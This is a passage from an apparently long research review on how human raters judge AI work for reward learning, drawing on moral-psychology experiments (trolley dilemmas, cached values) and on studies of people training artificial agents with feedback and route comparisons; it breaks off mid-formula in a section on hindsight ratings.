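*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar split between 28 trained readers and 516 general readers over prompted writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The two studies may share some experts, so they may not be independent evidence. A difference in taste also doesn't show that the public is wrong.

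Expertise helps less when a case is hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that subject specialists labelling texts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on easy texts but only 60 per cent on hard ones, and agreement among non-specialists fell similarly. Developers also need to verify claimed expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5 per cent when deciding whether the word "they" was singular or plural, while the rest scored 69.0 per cent.

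None of these studies tested whether raters looked ahead or used cached values. The experts' reasons for preferring a passage don't settle the question, because people often can't say what guided a quick judgement.

### Experience of human work and unfamiliar solutions

An expert who has learned from human work may misjudge an AI system's work because the same cues no longer mean the same thing. This is an inference from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and no study cited here tests it directly.

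Suppose a reviewer has found that human programmers write careful comments for 80 per cent of their sound changes and 20 per cent of their unsound ones. If sound and unsound changes are equally common, a change with careful comments has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Now suppose an AI system writes careful comments for 95 per cent of its changes, whether or not they are sound. The chance falls to 50 per cent, because the comments are no longer evidence of quality. A reviewer who still relies on the old association will be too trusting, and the reward model will learn to score careful comments highly.

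Experts can often tell when a case is unusual, which should prompt them to think harder. But an AI system's solution may look ordinary while working in an unusual way, giving the reviewer no reason to look more closely. A reviewer might also mark down a sound solution because no colleague would have written it that way, much as strong chess players, according to Campitelli and colleagues, sometimes choose a familiar move over a better one.

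The closest evidence comes from research proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out proposals written by experts or by a language model, and expert reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing which were which. According to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers had given the human proposals an average of 4.83 for expected effectiveness, and the finished projects scored 4.78. The average for the AI proposals fell from 6.00 to 4.13. The experts' predictions were therefore about right on average for human proposals but nearly two points too high for AI ones.

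We would expect this if the reviewers relied on signs that indicate quality in human proposals but not in AI ones. But the AI proposals might also have had practical flaws that nobody could have spotted on paper, and the study didn't examine which cues the reviewers used. Looking ahead offers only partial protection, because a reviewer who doesn't understand how an unfamiliar solution works can't reliably predict what it will do.

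## Experiments on moral judgement

Moral psychologists often ask people to judge what somebody else did or should do, so their experiments resemble rating more than most of those described so far. Many use versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the only way to stop it is to throw a person in front of it. Most people accept diverting the trolley but few accept pushing the person, although both acts kill one person and save five.

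Psychologists often call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that acts are right if they produce the most well-being, and rejecting it "deontological", after theories in which some acts are wrong regardless of their results. These labels describe only the answers, and people can reach either answer in several ways.

### A value attached to the act

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) argues that reason and emotion both contribute to each answer to the trolley problem, whether a person favours saving five lives or resists pushing someone to save them. A person must care about the five lives to act on the numbers, and must process details of the act to react to a push but not to a switch. An older explanation attributed support for saving the five to reason and resistance to the push to emotion.

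He proposes instead that the conflict is between model-free and model-based evaluation. Pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so most of us have cached a low value for it. Flipping a switch has no such history. Weighing the consequences takes only a small mental model, with five deaths on one branch and one on the other. The two kinds of evaluation therefore disagree about the push but not about the switch.

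The proposal also explains why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Cached values attach much more to actions than to doing nothing, so only the poisoning triggers a negative value. Brain imaging offers some support. People with more activity in regions linked to deliberate control condemned harmful omissions more strongly, but there was no such link for harmful actions.

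People also judge harm more severely when it is the means to a good end than when it is a side effect. Cushman suggests that adopting a goal is a mental action that can have its own cached value. Pushing requires the goal of harming a person, which has usually turned out badly, while flipping the switch requires only the goal of diverting a trolley.

Crockett, who made a similar proposal in the same year, explains this last pattern differently. She adds a third system, the Pavlovian one, which makes people recoil by reflex from signs of something bad. Because of this reflex, a person imagining a chain of events may stop at the first bad outcome. If each life saved counts as +1 and each death as −1, diverting the trolley towards one man comes to 5 − 1 = +4, and so does dropping him through a trapdoor so that his body stops it. Someone who cuts off every branch at a death gets +5 for the side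 track, because the rescue lies on a separate branch, but 0 for the trapdoor, because the rescue comes only after the death.

A person could therefore condemn using the trapdoor because they did not think far enough ahead, even without a cached value for using it. Similarly, a code reviewer who stops thinking once a change leads to a crash might miss that the crash protects records.

Some aversions to acts may not come from experience. Cushman accepts that the aversion to incest probably has an innate basis, so people who condemn an act regardless of its consequences did not necessarily learn to do so from past outcomes.

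### Aversion to harmless violence

If a bad value attaches to the act itself, the act should feel bad even when it can't hurt anyone. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 volunteers in *Simulating Murder* (2012). One group carried out five pretend attacks. They hit a plastic pipe under a research assistant's trouser leg with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenters stressed each time that nobody would get hurt.

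The researchers measured resistance in the blood vessels, which tends to rise when people feel threatened. It rose by an average of 75 units while people waited to carry out an attack, 34 while they waited to watch one, and 29 while they waited to perform a harmless action. Imagining a victim's pain should affect performers and watchers about equally, so the extra rise probably came from the prospect of performing the act. But the performers did not report a worse mood than the watchers. The researchers also excluded 33 people from the physiological analysis, for reasons such as faulty equipment.

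Raters are in the same position as the watchers, who reacted little more than people doing something harmless. An aversion to performing an act might still influence how people judge others who perform it. In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how much it would upset them to do something harmless that looks violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and to see someone suffer, for example by stepping on broken glass. The same people then judged six dilemmas in which somebody else could harm one person to save several.

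Among 330 people, aversion to the acts and aversion to the suffering predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. The researchers worried that the questions about aversion had influenced the judgements that followed. In a later experiment, they mixed these questions with many unrelated ones and asked each of two groups of 73 people about only one kind of aversion. Aversion to the acts then correlated with condemnation at 0.49, and aversion to suffering at 0.15, which was not significant. In another experiment, aversion to the acts predicted judgements that 93 people had made two to three years earlier, though those judgements were about what they themselves should do.

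Miller and colleagues suggest that we judge other people's acts partly by imagining how it would feel to perform them. If so, a programmer might mark down an AI system's code because writing it would feel wrong, even if the code is safe in this program. But the correlations don't show where the aversion comes from. Strict principles about violence might make people find a stage stabbing more upsetting. In their final experiment, which varied the acts instead of comparing people, how unpleasant an act was to perform and how much suffering it caused both had large, separate effects on how wrong people thought it was.

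### Learning to avoid harming someone else

Unlike the experiments above, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) studied people as they learned a value. It used a version of the two-step task in which the outcome was an electric shock or no shock. The shocks counted against the player in some blocks and against a stranger in others. At the end, each person received a tenth of the shocks counted against them.

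Among the 36 people analysed, the average weight on planning was 0.55 when they chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. They were more likely to change their first choice after a shock to the stranger, whether or not that choice usually led to the place where the shock occurred. Signs of planning were about equally strong in both conditions, so people seemed to add model-free learning without giving up planning.

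The same people rated how far they agreed that it can be right to harm an innocent person to help several others. Those who rejected such harm more strongly tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger, as Cushman and Crockett would predict. The correlation was 0.37. But the analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to strong.

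Another result fits the theory less well. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. Several measures of model-free learning were associated with sensitivity to the suffering. If cached values make certain acts feel wrong, the most model-free learners should have been especially sensitive to the unpleasantness of the act. Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which might explain the link. A model-free learner in this task could then be someone who reacts strongly to having hurt a person, rather than someone who ignores consequences.

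People might also have made less effort for a stranger, or become distracted after causing a shock. Lockwood and colleagues consider lower effort unlikely because reaction times were similar in both conditions and choices after painless outcomes didn't differ, but they don't rule out either explanation. Muddled planning is also possible, as in other versions of the task. The results also depend on people learning immediately whether they had caused harm, which raters seldom do.

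### Learning which way of deciding works

People may also learn from experience how to decide. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments on this, with 2,328 participants in total. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas and saw the outcome of every choice before the next dilemma. In each dilemma, one option followed a moral rule, while the other broke it but seemed likely to do more good, so cost–benefit reasoning favoured it.

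In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man has frozen on the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him, but it will let the people below escape. For half of the participants, cost–benefit reasoning always led to the better outcome. If they pushed the man, everyone else survived, and if they didn't, everyone on the ladder and below it drowned. For the other half, following the rule always led to the better outcome. If they left the man alone, he soon fell by himself and the others escaped, but if they pushed him, he brought the ladder down and nobody was saved.

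The outcomes changed what people chose. In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last when that option succeeded, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent when following rules succeeded.

Participants could have learned that certain acts turn out well, or that a certain strategy for choosing acts does. To separate the two, Maier and colleagues varied whether cost–benefit reasoning favoured taking action. In the ferry dilemma, it does. In another dilemma, a vet must decide whether to quit a laboratory that develops vaccines by experimenting on animals. Here cost–benefit reasoning favours staying, while the moral rule favours taking action by quitting. Suppose that a participant pushes the man off the ladder and the passengers survive. The participant becomes more likely to quit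 the laboratory if they learn that taking action works, but more likely to stay if they learn that weighing costs and benefits works.

Learning about a strategy can be model-free or model-based. A model-free learner stores a value for each strategy, as it would for an action, and updates it with the person's own rating of how good the result was, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, a rating of 0.6 for the ferry outcome raises the value of cost–benefit reasoning to 0.12. A model-based learner instead estimates how likely each strategy is to lead to a good outcome. Someone whose initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen two good and two bad outcomes would start with an estimate of 2/4 and raise it to 3/5 after one good outcome.

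Maier and colleagues fitted these models to people's choices. In the second experiment, model-based learning about strategies best described 79 per cent of participants when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 19 per cent when following rules succeeded. When rules succeeded, 62 per cent seemed to learn instead whether acting or refraining led to good outcomes. This may be because weighing costs and benefits is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules. Learning that telling the truth leads to good outcomes doesn't help much if the next dilemma is about killing. The comparison also tested only a crude version of learning about acts, which treated pushing a man and quitting a job as the same act.

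Answers to questions asked after the dilemmas gave more evidence of model-based learning. Participants read new dilemmas and rated how likely each option was to turn out well, from 0 to 100. People who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed rated cost–benefit actions about 8 points more promising than doing nothing, while people who had seen rules succeed rated those actions about 5 points less promising. The pattern reversed for actions required by a rule. The outcomes had therefore changed what people expected to happen, not only what they preferred.

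To look for cached values, the researchers asked people to imagine harmless violence, such as firing a prop gun at a fellow actor. People who had seen rule-breaking end badly reported no more distress than the others. But thirteen outcomes in a story may be too few to change a lifelong feeling about guns, and the question could have missed a cached value attached to a strategy rather than an act. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings of likely outcomes have a weakness too, because someone who had simply come to dislike breaking rules might justify the feeling afterwards by predicting that breaking them would end badly.

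What people learned from the dilemmas also affected their later views and donations, at least for those who showed signs of learning about strategies. In the fourth experiment, an average of about two hours after the dilemmas, 727 people took part in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers. Among the strategy learners, those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed expressed more utilitarian views. They also gave more to charities that did good in ways that broke a moral rule, such as one that supports deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research. Across all participants, the effect on donations was small. It was barely significant in the second experiment and not significant in the third.

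Before each choice, participants also rated how morally right the proposed action was. These ratings changed less than the choices did, and the change was significant in only some of the experiments, although a combined analysis of all four found an effect. This weaker result may be the most relevant one for raters because they also give judgements, so the results for choices may overstate how much raters would learn.

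### Why following a rule doesn't prove cached evaluation

Suppose a reviewer rejects every change that contains a catch-all error handler, even in programs where it would do no harm. The reviewer may be applying a guideline, though the same behaviour could also come from a cached value. Checking each change against a guideline takes deliberate thought, but it doesn't require predicting consequences or using a value learned from past results.

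Cushman recognises rule-following as a limit of his theory, because it combines a judgement about the act with the kind of controlled thinking usually associated with weighing outcomes. To reconcile the two, he suggests that the rule might become part of an automatic system through cached values, or that people might have cached a good value for the mental act of applying a rule. Either could be true of some raters, but we can't infer that from the fact that they follow rules.

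People can also follow a rule because they expect better results from it than from their own calculations. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer who underestimated the chance of a hidden failure still picked the catch-all handler. A reviewer who knows they tend to underestimate such risks would do better to reject all catch-all handlers in important programs. In Maier's experiments, the participants who learned to follow moral rules did so because of the consequences. About half of all participants chose the rule in the first dilemma, but models without learning best described only about 5 per cent of participants.

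Changing the facts could distinguish some of these cases. If reviewers learn that hidden failures are harmless in a particular program, those who follow the rule because of its results should make an exception. Those with a cached dislike of the handler would still mark it down, but so would those who think guidelines have no exceptions, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a value is cached. Adding a distracting task might help, since people need working memory to apply an explicit rule but very little to look up a cached value.

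A reward model could learn the same penalty from all of these raters, but they may respond differently if a developer withdraws the guideline. Raters who were only applying it can stop penalizing catch-all handlers at once, while those with a cached dislike of the handlers may need to see many of them work well before they stop.

### Deadlines, distraction and stress

If rejecting a sacrifice comes from a cached value and accepting it comes from foresight, people in a hurry should reject it more often. Cushman cites Suter and Hertwig's (2011) experiment on time limits as evidence that acceptance depends more on controlled thinking. He also cites one experiment in which a second task made people more likely to reject the sacrifice, and another in which it slowed those who accepted it.

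Crockett predicted that stress would also lead to more rejections, and cited a report of this effect by Youssef and colleagues (2012). Her prediction relied on evidence that stress makes people more model-free, but later experiments on non-moral choices have often failed to confirm this. Stress could still affect moral judgements in some other way, perhaps by strengthening the reflexive recoil she describes.

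Bago and De Neys (2019) challenged the idea that people reach the utilitarian answer by overruling their first reaction. They asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first under a tight deadline while doing a memory task, and then with as much time as they liked. Most of those whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. Deliberation can change people's minds, but people often reach the utilitarian answer without it.

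The quick answers didn't necessarily come from cached values. A quick acceptance could be a fast model-based judgement, because a trolley problem specifies who will live and who will die, and comparing those outcomes takes very little foresight. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* points out that analyses that use only people's final choices reveal little about the process behind them.

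Raters usually have to work out the consequences for themselves, which can take much longer than comparing five deaths with one. Bago and De Neys's results therefore do not guarantee that hurried raters will consider consequences.

### Judging someone who acts from habit

Raters may also form an opinion about how the work was produced. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge someone who seems to act from habit. In their main scenario, a man starting a new job learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. His doorknobs at home turn either clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on the version of the story.

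Participants predicted which way he would turn the knob on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so people expected his habit to interfere even though he knew about the fault. In a further experiment, participants expected more interference if he was in a hurry. When his habit conflicted with the warning, the average was 33 if he acted immediately and 64 if he hesitated first. Distraction had a similar effect to hurry. People's everyday idea of habit therefore resembles the scientific one in several ways.

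People don't always allow for habit when they predict what others will do. In one experiment, participants watched a character take the same route home eight times before a shortcut opened, and 86 per cent predicted that he would take the shortcut. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute too much behaviour to planning, but they had no measure of how often real commuters would miss the shortcut.

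Participants also treated habit as a partial excuse. When the man turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day, they rated his blame at 69 out of 100 if his knobs at home turned clockwise, but 48 if they turned anticlockwise. In both cases he had received the same warning, made the same movement and caused the same harm. Participants also blamed him less if he was distracted, but being in a hurry made no difference.

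If raters judged AI systems the same way, they might be lenient towards an error that looks like a familiar routine. A reward model trained on their scores would then learn a smaller penalty for a catch-all handler that seems to come from a standard template than for an equally damaging one that looks deliberate. Asking raters how much harm a change would do, instead of how much blame the system deserves for making it, might reduce the problem. But Gershman's participants were blaming a person, and people may not excuse the habits of software.

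## Experiments in which people train or rate artificial agents

The closest evidence on how people rate comes from experiments in which they score or compare an artificial agent's behavior. The agent is usually a cartoon dog or van on a small grid. Researchers know where each step on the grid leads, so they can check whether the ratings depend on it.

### The same step from a bad dog and a good one

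In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing and the labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

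The researchers had programmed the dog in advance. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers rated the same first step and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

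On average, trainers gave the step positive feedback if the dog had been behaving badly and negative feedback otherwise. Many earlier algorithms for learning from human feedback assumed that this feedback depends on the action and the trainer's goal, but not on how the learner has been behaving.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

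This version, unlike the optimal advantage, compares an action with the agent's current behaviour. V(s) is therefore the value of carrying on as usual from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then carrying on as usual. As an invented example, suppose the route through the green squares is worth −10, the detour −6 and the shortest permitted route −4. The table compares the resulting advantages with the feedback people gave.

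| The dog's usual route | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | −6 − (−10) = +4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −6 − (−6) = 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | −6 − (−4) = −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

The advantage explains why the feedback changed sign, but it doesn't explain the middle row. A dog that behaves as it usually does has an advantage of zero, yet people punished the alright dog at least as much as the good one. They may have compared the dog's behavior with the best route as well as with its past behavior, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

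Raters could respond this way without much foresight, by comparing the dog's new step with the usual route they remembered. This comparison resembles the prediction error in model-free learning.

Feedback of this kind is a problem for a reward model that predicts a single score for each action. If half the ratings of the detour came from trainers of bad dogs and half from trainers of good ones, the best single prediction would be about −0.5, close to "do nothing", although neither group was neutral on average. Pairwise comparisons should reduce this problem, because V(s) cancels out when a rater compares two actions from the same state, leaving only the difference between their Q values. The Q values can still change as the agent improves, because they depend on what it will do next.

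### How COACH learns from feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After each action, it changes the numbers θ that control the agent's behaviour:

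Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the person's feedback, α is the learning rate and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it is more likely to take.

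If the feedback is an advantage, praise for the right action shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the right action has a value of 10 and the wrong one 0. An agent that picks the right one half the time has an average value of 5, so the right action has an advantage of 5. Once the agent picks it 90 per cent of the time, the average is 9 and the advantage is only 1. A trainer can therefore stop praising a behaviour the agent has learned, and COACH will leave that behaviour unchanged.

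An older algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a sample of a fixed score for the action and picks the action with the highest predicted score. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot, first giving it many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then training it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it had lowered the predicted score for staying still.

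With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH is designed for.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy under two other kinds of feedback, in which the trainer reports only the immediate reward or only whether each action was right. This happens because COACH ignores the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. In their example, going right earns a reward of about 10 at once, while going left earns about 4 and then another 10. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless. Shah and colleagues proved that a modified version converges under all three kinds of feedback,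 although, like other methods of this type, it may find only a local optimum.

### Rewards as messages

A trainer who praises a learner may intend the praise as a reward to accumulate or as a signal that the learner did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these people intend.

The experiment used a garden of nine tiles in a three-by-three square. A dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flowerbeds. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each correct step and −0.5 for each wrong one. A dog that walks straight to the house earns four rewards, for a total of +2, and the lesson ends. It could instead go up, up and right, then down through two flowerbed tiles and left, back to where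 it started. On this loop it earns four rewards, including one for leaving the flowerbed, and two punishments, for a total of +1. It can repeat the loop forever, so a dog that maximises its total reward never goes home.

A learner that treats feedback as a message, using it to infer which route the trainer probably has in mind, has no reason to circle back to collect the same praise again, because that would only confirm what it has already inferred. Suppose it considers two routes equally likely and expects praise with probability 0.8 for a step on the intended route and 0.2 for any other step. If the trainer praises a step that belongs to only one of the routes, the probability of that route rises to 0.8. Praise for a second such step on the same route raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

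In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from a shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked whether a dog would accept trade-offs such as two scoldings for three praises. Based on the answers, 36 of the 39 people's ratings had created at least one loop that a dog would gladly repeat. The six-step loop through the flowerbed earned an average of +1.20.

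Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new scales, in case people had thought of praise as a message and a biscuit as a reward to collect. One scale had only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other had only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The results hardly differed: 36 of 40 people produced loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one. Later experiments, which used a dog that improved over time and artificial learners that adapted to the feedback, also showed a strong bias towards communication.

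Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe such rewards as indicating whether the learner is headed in the right direction. Exact advantages could not produce these loops, although the description resembles one of an advantage. When the result of each step is certain and later rewards count in full, the advantage of a step is its own reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. When these advantages are summed around a loop, each state's value is added once and subtracted once, so only the rewards of the steps remain. If each step carries a small penalty for the time it takes, the total is negative. People therefore either praised progress too much or punished backward steps too little for their scores to be true advantages.

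A statistical procedure also found two large groups among the trainers. The 15 people in one group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The 16 in the other rewarded a step onto any path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the dog's task, so most of them had understood the goal. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route. Or they may have scored each tile as good or bad without considering where the dog was going, as someone relying on a cached value or a simple rule would.

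### Comparing routes for a delivery van

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which contains the proofs about regret and partial return, also tested both ideas on human raters. The test used a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50. Each move costs one or two dollars, depending on the road surface, and there are coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. People learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, then drove two rounds on the test map. Afterward, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes.

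*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* had 1,812 preferences from 50 people after removing those who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. Unlike partial return, regret also depends on whether the van's position improved or worsened along the route.

The first test held the difference in partial return constant to see whether the change in position still affected preferences. People tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, both among pairs that differed by one dollar and among pairs that differed by two, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

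The second test compared how well the two formulas predicted preferences that the researchers had not used to fit them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. Regret describes the preferences better, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about individual choices unexplained. Some mismatch with regret was expected, because the researchers had chosen a task in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route.

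In the third test, the researchers trained a reward function on the preferences under each formula and calculated the best policy for it. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula more often led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did, although the policies from regret usually still earned slightly more reward. The partial return results included a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, the policy from partial return performed worse than moving the van at random.

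These results show that people care about where a route leaves the van, but not that they calculate regret, because the main comparisons did not include bootstrapped return, which also depends on the final position. The result of every move in this game was certain, so the results could not show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or the expected outcome.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that in some tests, simulated robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. They suggested that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which would help a robot learn. But the comparisons in those tests came from software that ranked clips by their true reward, so a learned reward can reflect anticipated reward even if no human rater has looked ahead.

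### Changing how raters judge

Developers could also try to influence raters so that their preferences fit the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three ways of doing this in the same delivery game.

The first was to show one group of raters each route's partial return and another group its regret, while a control group saw neither. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers, but in both groups their ratings moved closer to the formula behind the numbers they saw. This shows that ratings are easy to influence, but developers couldn't use this method because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

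The second was training people to calculate either partial return or regret. They practised with feedback and then rated routes without seeing the numbers. Both kinds of training worked when the game stayed the same. In a further experiment, people trained in the delivery game and then rated routes in a new one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Those who had learned partial return still applied it, but the ratings of those who had learned regret were no closer to regret than the control group's.

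The third was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. They also tried rewording the question in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly.

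| Method | Raters per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, new game | 10 | yes | no |
| New question | 9 | yes, slightly | not significantly |
| New question, game with tunnels | 10 | not tested | not significantly |

In the tunnel game, the researchers also asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to the van's prospects after the route, including any luck in the tunnels. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, and not significantly towards the formula the researchers intended. With ten people per group, this could easily be a chance result, but developers shouldn't assume that raters will read a question as intended.

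The researchers suspect that regret training didn't carry over to a new game because calculating regret while learning the game was too tiring. People who had learned regret did report more trouble focusing and following the method than people who had learned partial return. Their explanation also fits the laboratory evidence that planning needs working memory, but the experiment did not vary mental load. A simpler explanation is that the training had less room to make a difference, because untrained raters in the new game already judged fairly closely by regret.

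Calculating regret tired people out, but untrained raters who had never heard of it gave similar answers without apparent difficulty. They must have been using an easier method, perhaps a rough impression of whether the van was making progress. The researchers suggest training this quick intuition instead of explicit calculation, though they have not tested the idea.

Ratings that follow a formula more closely don't always produce a better reward function. People trained on partial return in the delivery game followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their ratings did comparatively badly, which the researchers attribute to the information that partial return leaves out. Regret training in the new game brought ratings no closer to regret, yet the resulting reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the control group.

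### Playing differently when an AI is learning

Raters may also change their behaviour because they know a system will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed how they played to teach AI the routines they wanted it to follow. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI held out more often for a fair share, even if it cost them a few dollars (WashU, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*).

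This could be foresight, since a person who expects the AI to make decisions later has a reason to set it a good example now. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, put foresight and fairness in conflict by telling some people that the AI would respond to proposals they themselves would make in a later session. For these people, accepting an offer of 1 dollar out of 10 would earn a dollar now and teach the AI to accept low offers, so they could later propose the same split and keep 9 dollars. Rejecting it would lose money in both sessions. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

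This experiment is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether people think ahead when they train an AI, but their choices alone can't show whether they do. Someone who had thought carefully about the later session might still reject the offer because they cared more about making the AI fair than about the money. A quick rejection could also come from a cached value, a social rule or a flash of anger.

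According to GovTech, people who came back two or three days later still played as they had in the first session, even though the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI. This looks like a habit, but the first session gave them only about five minutes of practice, and the experience may instead have made them care more about fairness.

Players in the ultimatum game decide what to do with their own money, and the AI learns by copying them, whereas raters who compare two chatbot answers usually have nothing to lose by being fair. The more general finding probably applies to both groups: people who know they are teaching may give the answer they want the system to learn instead of the one they would otherwise have given. Training a reward model on their ratings as if they were ordinary preferences would then be a mistake.

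### Foresight, memory or a simple rule

Raters use information about the future. In the delivery game, they gave credit for a better position before it had earned any money. But none of these experiments shows whether raters worked out where a route would lead or retrieved a value they already had.

The delivery game gives some reason to doubt that raters relied on values cached from experience of the map. They had driven on it only twice before they started rating, so they can't have learned from outcomes how good most of its hundred squares were. But they could have relied on a value learned elsewhere, since most people have long experience of getting closer to a destination being good. A simple rule, such as "towards the marker is good, towards the sheep is bad", would also produce many of the same answers.

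Two changes to the game could separate these possibilities. After raters have driven around the map long enough to learn which squares are good, the researchers could move the destination, tell the raters, and immediately ask them to compare the same routes again. Raters who rely on values cached for each square would give their old answers, while planners and people who follow the simple rule would change theirs. Next, the researchers could leave the destination where it is but announce that a road leading to it has closed. A van on that road would still look close to its destination, so only raters who work out where the road now leads would rate the route lower.

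## Studies of ratings given before and after the outcome is known

The raters in the delivery game knew the rules and could see the whole map. People who rate an AI system's advice often have to learn the facts from the system itself, so it can change what they expect to happen and therefore how they rate the advice. Developers can avoid some of this influence by collecting hindsight feedback, which people give after learning the outcome, instead of foresight feedback, which they give beforehand. But hindsight feedback introduces another error, because people tend to mark down good decisions that turned out badly by chance.

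### How an answer changes the rater's forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe a foresight rating as an average over the states the world might be in. In simplified form:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s)

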